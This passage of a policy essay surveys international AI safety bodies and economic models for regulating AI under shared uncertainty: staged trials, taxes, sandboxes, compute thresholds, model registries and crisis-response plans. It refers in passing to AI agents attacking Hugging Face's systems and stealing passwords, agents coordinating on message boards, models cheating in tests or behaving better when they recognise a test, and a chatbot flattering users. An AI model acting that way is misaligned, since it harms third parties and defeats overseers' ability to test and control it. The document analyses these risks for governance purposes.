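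China launched its association in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. With a coalition, the government doesn't have to choose one of them to lead on AI safety.

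As of June 2025, the association did not test models itself, but several of its members did. They checked, for instance, whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals or produced content that the government considers harmful to China's image. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these tests were. They thought a recent speech by President Xi Jinping might show the association's influence, but it had not yet led to substantial safety rules in China. Its main achievement was to give foreign institutes somebody to talk to. One of its leading figures, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

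### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February, over American objections. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Members serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel is not allowed to consider military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel inventoried more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary promises, and found that their effects were rarely measured. It also listed seven areas where it could not draw confident conclusions, including how much AI raises the risk that terrorists or other private groups will use biological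 or chemical weapons. Governments can use this list to decide which studies to fund.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its latest brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. It covers the attack on Hugging Face and draws on the two main investigations, Hugging Face's disclosures and wider research. The panel released the brief less than four weeks after those investigations came out, partly because it published an unedited version. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and other fields deal with similar problems, but makes no recommendations.

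The brief therefore has the same gaps as its sources, including the lack of an independent account of the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. The forty scientists who endorsed it could check whether its conclusions followed from the published facts, but they could not look for facts that OpenAI had left out. Their endorsement could make readers more confident in the account of the missed warnings than the evidence allows.

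In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They want more attention to liability, and they think the panel reads human motives into model-generated text. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel does say that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", but it calls the agents' goals the more serious concern.

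Both concerns are reasonable. A court can hold OpenAI responsible for its decision to resume the tests without settling what went on inside the models. But a developer that wants to prevent a repeat needs to know why the agents behaved as they did, and it would not learn that from a damages award.

### Do these bodies create knowledge or certify it?

Panels and open drafting processes have mostly confirmed that nobody yet understands the risks. The forecasts in the 2026 safety report and the UN panel's inventory come closest to new findings, but neither revealed an unknown danger in a model. None of these bodies has discovered anything comparable to the message boards at OpenAI or the cheating that AISI saw in its tests. People who could read transcripts or run the models found those.

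Knowledge that a panel certifies can still be new to the people who have to decide. The UN panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A minister in such a country cannot judge whether METR's methods are sound or whether a company is exaggerating. If scientists from every region have sorted the strong evidence from the weak, the minister learns something useful that she could not have worked out alone.

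But governments should not count agreement between these bodies as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and led part of the work on the EU code. Several members of the UN panel have also advised on the safety report or helped write it. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's adviser on the 2025 edition. The bodies also read much of the same research and cite one another, so they might all repeat an error in an influential study.

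Consensus can also hide disagreements that governments need to know about. The UN panel's mandate includes documenting them, but its report carries a general notice that members broadly agree and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises this as a smoothed consensus. If 38 members thought a risk serious and two did not, a government might act differently than if the panel had split evenly. It would take a panel little extra time to publish how many members held each view on its main conclusions, along with the minority's reasons.

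### Are common definitions and trust needed first?

Defenders of these processes can reply that other arrangements depend on them. Institutes cannot compare test results if they mean different things by "autonomy", and companies are unlikely to show sensitive data to people they don't trust. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that institutions without this balance lose authority.

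At least one term has spread. The UN panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma", citing the 2026 safety report. The panel also defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A reporting rule based on this definition could cover near misses, which California's loss-of-control category leaves out.

But choosing a definition involves political judgement too. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU. He argues that each revision has made the people who design and train the systems less visible. A regulator who started from such a definition might look for faults in the machine before asking who decided to release it.

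The panels are also trusted less than their formal independence would suggest. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The panel names its donors but, according to the *Tech Policy Press* article, does not disclose amounts, conditions or individual members' interests. The article adds that this is not evidence of capture. Publishing those details would be an easy way to address the suspicion.

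The UN's climate panel builds trust in another way. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which is slow and lets them soften the wording, but makes it awkward for them to reject the science later. The AI panels have instead chosen independence and speed, which suits a field that changes every few months. However, a government can ignore their findings without contradicting anything it has approved.

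The claim that definitions and trust must come first is only partly right. METR and Redwood Research gained access to OpenAI within about ten days of the company's announcement, without an international body first defining anything. A shared definition can also spread a mistake. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which makes the two states' reports easy to compare but also repeats the definition's weakness on near misses.

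## How should rules be designed when regulator and firm must both learn?

A faulty definition does less damage if lawmakers have planned from the start how to correct it. Rules for frontier AI are bound to contain such mistakes, because lawmakers and companies are both still learning what the technology does. Economists have studied how to write rules in this situation, mostly with simple mathematical models in which nobody knows at first how much harm a product will do.

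### Test first, then release or withdraw

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a company that has built an AI system and can sell it over two periods. In the first period, it can sell to everyone, to a limited number of test users or to nobody. In the second, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the system. Some of the harm falls on people who don't use the system, and this harm grows in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows the harm per user, but the company expects it to be lower than society does.

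The chance that a trial with m testers reveals the answer is (m/k)^a, where k is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning it and m is at most k. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so each extra tester adds less to that chance than the one before. If k is 10,000 and a is ½, then 100 testers give a 10% chance of learning the answer, 2,500 give a 50% chance, and 10,000 give a 100% chance.

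In a simplified version with invented numbers, each user gains 10 from the system, and the company charges a price that captures the whole gain. The harm per user is either 2 or 22. Society puts the chance of the higher figure at 50%, while the company puts it at 30%.

| Per user | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm is 22 | 50% | 30% |
| Expected harm | 12 | 8 |
| Expected gain from releasing now, after subtracting the harm | −2 | +2 |
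| Expected gain from a perfect test, with release only if the harm is 2 | 4 | 5.6 |

Only the company would release the system now. A perfect test would let the regulator withdraw the system if the harm is 22 and release it, for a gain of 8, if the harm is 2. Society expects the lower harm half the time, so the test is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 for each eventual user. The company would value the test more than that if it had to pay for the harm. But it can learn the same thing by selling to everyone now, and it expects to make 2 per user in the meantime.

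### Why a tax on harm is not enough

Economists usually recommend making companies pay for the harm they cause, which a government can do afterwards through a tax or a lawsuit. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly if the company and society agree about the risk, but in the example they disagree. The company expects to collect 10 per user and pay 8 for harm, so it releases the system. If the harm turns out to be 22, the company pays only after people have suffered, and it may not have enough money.

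The government could instead charge 12 per user in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. No company would then sell to everyone at a price of 10, whatever it believed. But the tax also has to produce a trial of the right size. The company loses 2 on each test user and accepts this for the chance of a profitable release later. A company that is confident of a good result will usually want a larger trial than is best for society. The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimistic companies more heavily if it knew what they believed, but if it asked, they would all claim to be pessimistic to get the lower tax.

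Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of users directly. If society expects the benefits to exceed the harm, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it permits a trial of a fixed size, looks at the results, and then approves the system or orders the company to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes, because any company at least as optimistic as society will want to use the whole allowance. A tax could achieve the same result only if it took away the company's revenue whenever the trial was the wrong size, which would in effect be a limit on users.

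In the example, suppose that a million people would eventually use the system and that a trial needs 10,000 users to guarantee an answer. Society expects to lose 2 on each tester, or 20,000 in total, and to gain 4 million from the information, so the regulator should allow the full trial.

The case for a limit is stronger when users overlook harm to themselves. They will then pay the full 10 for a chatbot that flatters them into bad decisions, and the company has even less reason to hold back.

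The recommendation suits shared ignorance. Guerreiro and colleagues write that the central problem in their setting is "shared uncertainty" rather than getting a well-informed company to reveal what it knows, and that a trial can reduce this uncertainty for both sides. They think liability works better when the company knows much more than the regulator and the two broadly agree about the risk. A regulator facing several kinds of AI risk may therefore need both approaches.

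The calculation relies on society's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the company is right that the chance of high harm is only 30%. A ban would then deprive society of a useful product. With a trial, society would lose much less, only the 2 per user it could have gained while waiting for the result. So requiring a trial is a fairly safe choice even for a regulator that doubts its own estimate.

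Under Knightian uncertainty, the regulator has no reliable estimate of the chance of high harm, but it can still work out how low that chance must be to justify a release. In the example, expected harm equals the benefit of 10 when the chance of high harm is 40%. Officials then only have to judge whether the true chance is above or below 40%. If reasonable people disagree, a test is probably worth running.

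### A test that misses the harm

No test of an AI system is perfect. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses the high harm with probability q. Society still gains 8 half the time, but with probability 0.5 × q it also releases a harmful system and loses 12 per user, so the test is worth 4 − 6q. If the test misses a third of harmful systems, its value falls from 4 to 2. Once q reaches two-thirds, the test is worth nothing, because a good result no longer justifies releasing the system.

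A test can miss harm because the AI system recognises the test and behaves better, or because the test measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did.

Small trials can also miss harms that appear only on a large scale. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial a fair sample of the full release. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for AI agents, since a test of three agents would probably not have revealed what hundreds of them would do with a message board.

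How much a trial without accidents should reassure a regulator depends on how likely the trial was to reveal a problem. Suppose society starts with a 50% estimate that a system is dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident in each month of a trial. A dangerous system would get through a year without an accident about 28% of the time, so after such a year society should lower its estimate to 22%, and a release looks justified. If the monthly chance is only 1%, a dangerous system would get through the year 89% of the time. The estimate should then fall only to 47%, and the regulator should still refuse the release.

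Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, warn of "weak optimism", in which a company that has seen no disaster becomes just confident enough to continue, although society would prefer it to stop. They show that under an ordinary tax on development, the losses from this can be unlimited in the worst case. They recommend a fixed fee and a firm limit on how far the company can develop the technology. Below the limit, the company pays no extra tax for continuing, so the tax gives it no reason to ignore bad news. The regulator should move the limit only when its own beliefs about safety change, because raising it in response to the company's confidence would remove the protection.

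### When nobody can undo a release

A regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot but cannot recall published model weights. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first period counts. The regulator then allows a system only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. In the example, it would forbid the system and never learn that the harm was 2.

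A company can keep an open model's weights private during a trial and publish them later, so the trial itself is reversible. Once the weights are published, the regulator cannot undo the release or correct a mistake, so testing before publication is especially valuable.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), studies technology that a company can expand but never scale back. People learn about the technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and lets the company expand at any speed up to that limit. The limit changes as the regulator learns.

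Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives society the best worst-case result, however the company learns. They assume the company knows at least as much as the regulator and has more to gain, or less to lose, from expansion than society does. If such a company expands more slowly than the law allows, it probably has a reason that society would share, such as a chance that bad news will soon arrive. But the regulator must still start from its own estimate of the danger, so the proof does not solve the problem of Knightian uncertainty.

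Other economists disagree about whether caution is worth the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that changing course is easier before many industries depend on the new tools. It reports that the two economists found taxes ineffective on their own and suggested combining them with rules that keep the technology in low-risk sectors.

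*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion because it assumes that people learn from real use, so delay postpones the knowledge as well as the benefits. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than releasing everything at once.

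| | How people learn about harm | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes | Adopt gradually, usually slowly at first |
| Gans | By using the technology | Adopt sooner, especially if people can reverse it |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a trial with a limited number of users | Test, then release or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) | From use and from waiting, when nobody can reverse a release | Limit the speed of expansion and adjust the limit |

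A regulator can make different assumptions about different AI risks. Teachers will learn how chatbots affect homework mainly by having students use them, and a school can stop if the results are bad. Biologists, however, did not have to give the public a new model to measure whether AI helps novices make a virus, and learning this from an epidemic would involve terrible harm. Gans's argument is therefore more convincing for harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, and Acemoglu and Lensman's for sudden or permanent ones.

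### Who sees the results?

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the result of a trial. In practice, the company usually has the conversations, complaints and technical logs. If the company hides a third of the high-harm results from a perfect test, the regulator is no better off than with a test that misses a third of harmful systems, and the value of the test again falls from 4 to 2.

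Competition may make this worse. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) studies a regulator that must decide whether to approve an innovation when only the firms know its effects. The paper finds that more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get the information it needs. As the number of firms and the expected benefit grow, the firms become less likely to persuade the regulator to approve.

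This is a problem of information asymmetry, so it does not apply directly when the firms don't know the answer either. But a trial can create that asymmetry in a single day if the company learns that its system is dangerous and the regulator does not. Permission to run a trial should therefore give the regulator, or an independent evaluator, the right to see the raw records during the trial. Waiting for a final summary would give a company in a close race too much opportunity to present the results favourably.

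### What have sandboxes taught authorities?

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product on a limited scale, under supervision, before wider release. This is the closest existing arrangement to the economists' trial. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

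Most of the evidence concerns benefits to companies. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli found that British firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. The authority's own 2017 review reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. The authority also learned that banks were refusing accounts to some of the firms, which was useful knowledge about the market but not about hidden dangers in a product.

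The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. In a sandbox, a national authority advises the company testing a system and can suspend the test if it reveals a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage. This gives companies some reason to be open about problems without leaving injured people to cover their own losses.

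Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, explain how lessons from a sandbox are supposed to change the law. They use a diagram from the sociologist James Coleman, known as a bathtub because its lines run down from society to individuals, across, and back up. The process has four steps:

1. The law puts pressure on companies. A small firm that makes recruitment software, for example, must ensure human oversight, but the Act does not say exactly what that means for its product.
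2. The firm and the national authority work out an answer in the sandbox and record it in a joint exit report.
3. National authorities, the AI Office and standards bodies compare the reports and look for patterns.
4. The European Commission uses the patterns to revise the detailed rules or propose changes to the Act.

The third step is essential because one company's experience is not enough to change the law. Lessons are also most easily lost at this step, because the officials in the middle decide what to pass on. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore want sandboxes to record requirements and test results in a common machine-readable format.

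They also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful. If a standards body fixes a detailed test too early, companies will try to pass it and stop asking whether it makes sense. In a trial reported in 2022, more than fifty companies tried to apply draft requirements of the AI Act and found parts of its rules on risk management, transparency and human oversight unclear or impractical. So companies can test a rule before it takes effect.

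A sandbox can clarify what a law means without revealing what a system will do. For example, it could produce an excellent definition of human oversight while everyone involved missed a fault in the software. Spain ran an early AI sandbox with twelve high-risk systems and used the experience to write guides to complying with the EU AI Act. There is little public evidence so far that any sandbox has revealed an AI danger that neither the company nor the authority expected.

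European sandboxes also give priority to small companies, which makes sense as a way to help with legal costs, but the biggest surprises of 2026 came from large developers. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, as a real example of the trial in their theory. Like their trial, it limited the number of users, but Anthropic chose them, and no authority set the size of the trial in advance or had to approve the next stage. Large technology companies looking for bugs are also a poor sample of the people who might use the model later.

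### Thresholds with a review date

Many AI rules apply only above a threshold, often measured in the computing power used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Any such threshold becomes less accurate over time. Suppose that developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. After three years they would need an eighth as much, so a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU's threshold, even though it should be covered. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring above the threshold a growing number of ordinary models that it should leave out.

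The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. California's arrangement gives elected politicians more control but is slower. A sensible compromise would let the regulator change the threshold within limits set by the legislature.

A review date forces officials to look at a rule they might otherwise neglect. But a year is a long time in AI, so a serious surprise should also trigger an early review. If OpenAI's message boards had triggered one in May, officials could have asked before the July attack whether the rules for internal testing were adequate.

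Lawmakers sometimes go further and make a law expire unless they renew it. This removes useless rules, but it can also remove useful ones by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. For a safety rule, it is better to keep the old version in force until lawmakers agree on a new one.

A threshold should not rise automatically every year, because that would loosen the rule even if nobody had learned anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn against this mistake in their 2024 paper. The regulator should have to publish the evidence for each change.

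### Registering models and agents

A regulator cannot run trials or choose thresholds sensibly if it does not know which models exist. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no register of frontier models. China has a register for algorithms and chatbots. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register for the most advanced models.

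Under Hadfield's proposal, developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, how large the model was, which tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. She proposed a starting threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. She chose it because governments knew so little about larger models, not because she thought danger began there. She expected the threshold to move as the frontier advanced.

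Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. This would give developers, including foreign ones, a strong reason to register. It would also create what Hadfield calls an "off-switch", because the government could suspend a registration and customers would have to stop using the model. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that other developers had not tested for, the government could suspend similar models while it investigated.

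The power to suspend a model needs safeguards. A hospital that relies on a suspended model could lose an important tool overnight, so hospitals would need a backup and the government would need the power to grant short exemptions. The law should define what justifies a suspension and let companies appeal. The US government removed two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without such a system. A register could make this power more predictable and easier to use.

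Hadfield's registration proposal covers developers who want to deploy a model in the country, so it would do little about models kept inside a company. It would have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The register should therefore also include powerful internal models. It would still list only known risks, so it would be most useful for deciding where to test next.

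Hadfield also wants AI agents to have registered identities that link them to a responsible person or company. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used registered identities, the company might have known at once whose agents they were. But agents that steal passwords might also hide their identities, so registration would probably help more with ordinary disputes over contracts and damage than with attacks.

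### Plans for failures nobody can predict

A company can decide how to respond to a failure without knowing what will cause it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies deal mostly with prevention. The policies contain triggers for action inside each company, but they do not set out what other companies or the government can expect when prevention fails.

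He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel whose members change regularly. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans.

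For example, plans could cover a scenario in which agents under test enter another company's computers. The developer could commit to stopping all similar tests and calling the victim within an hour. The other company could decide in advance whom to call if it detects an attack by unidentified agents. In July, a shared plan could have led every major developer, including OpenAI, to check its own tests as soon as Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents.

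Such plans are valuable under shared ignorance because a visible event can trigger them before anyone understands it, as with the takeover of OpenAI's software store. A plan that depends on a particular cause is much weaker, because the actual cause may be one that nobody imagined.

Organisations would also need a reason to keep their promises. Mengesha suggests that those with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also pay a deposit that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger occurred. The deposit is the better idea because lighter regulation would reward a company for writing well, and it could leave the regulator knowing less about companies whose plans are merely well written.

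Mengesha acknowledges that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that companies could file plans they cannot carry out, and that the registry could make everyone feel safer than they should. Regular exercises would help with all three. If a company has promised to stop its tests within 30 minutes, an official could call without warning and see whether anyone there knows how.

### The costs of rules that change

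Companies find it harder to plan when the rules keep changing. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys that link uncertainty about AI law to hesitation over investment, and they still regard legal certainty as the long-term goal. A large developer can hire lawyers to follow every change, while a small one may decide not to enter the market.

Regulators can reduce this cost by making the process predictable even when the result is not. They can change thresholds only on set dates, except in emergencies, and say in advance what kind of evidence would lead to a change. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that a regulator who adopts a speed limit like theirs would never have a reason to switch later to a different kind of rule, so companies can believe that the limit will last.

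Rules that depend on learning also create more opportunities for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials in a sandbox work closely with a company that understands the technology better than they do. If they learn mainly from developers, they may gradually adopt their optimism and raise a limit for the wrong reason. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that firms with more resources may steer technical standards towards what is convenient for industry, at the expense of people's rights. Mengesha adds that capture can work the other way, since officials may exaggerate threats to gain more power.

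Independent evaluators can help guard against both kinds of capture if they see the same records as the regulator and can publish their disagreements. Authorities should also publish exit reports from sandboxes, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Readers could then see whether an authority had approved every product it tested.

Perhaps the most common failure is that an authority learns something and then fails to act on it. Suppose the regulator in the worked example always approves the system after the trial, whatever the result. Society then loses 2 per user on average, as it would have without the trial. The information was worth 4 per user only because a bad result would have led to a withdrawal.

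Before each trial, an authority should have to state which results would lead it to approve the system, restrict it or order its withdrawal. After the trial, it should have to publish its decision and reasons by a fixed date. If officials cannot name any result that would change their minds, they should not allow the trial, because it would put test users at risk without affecting the decision.
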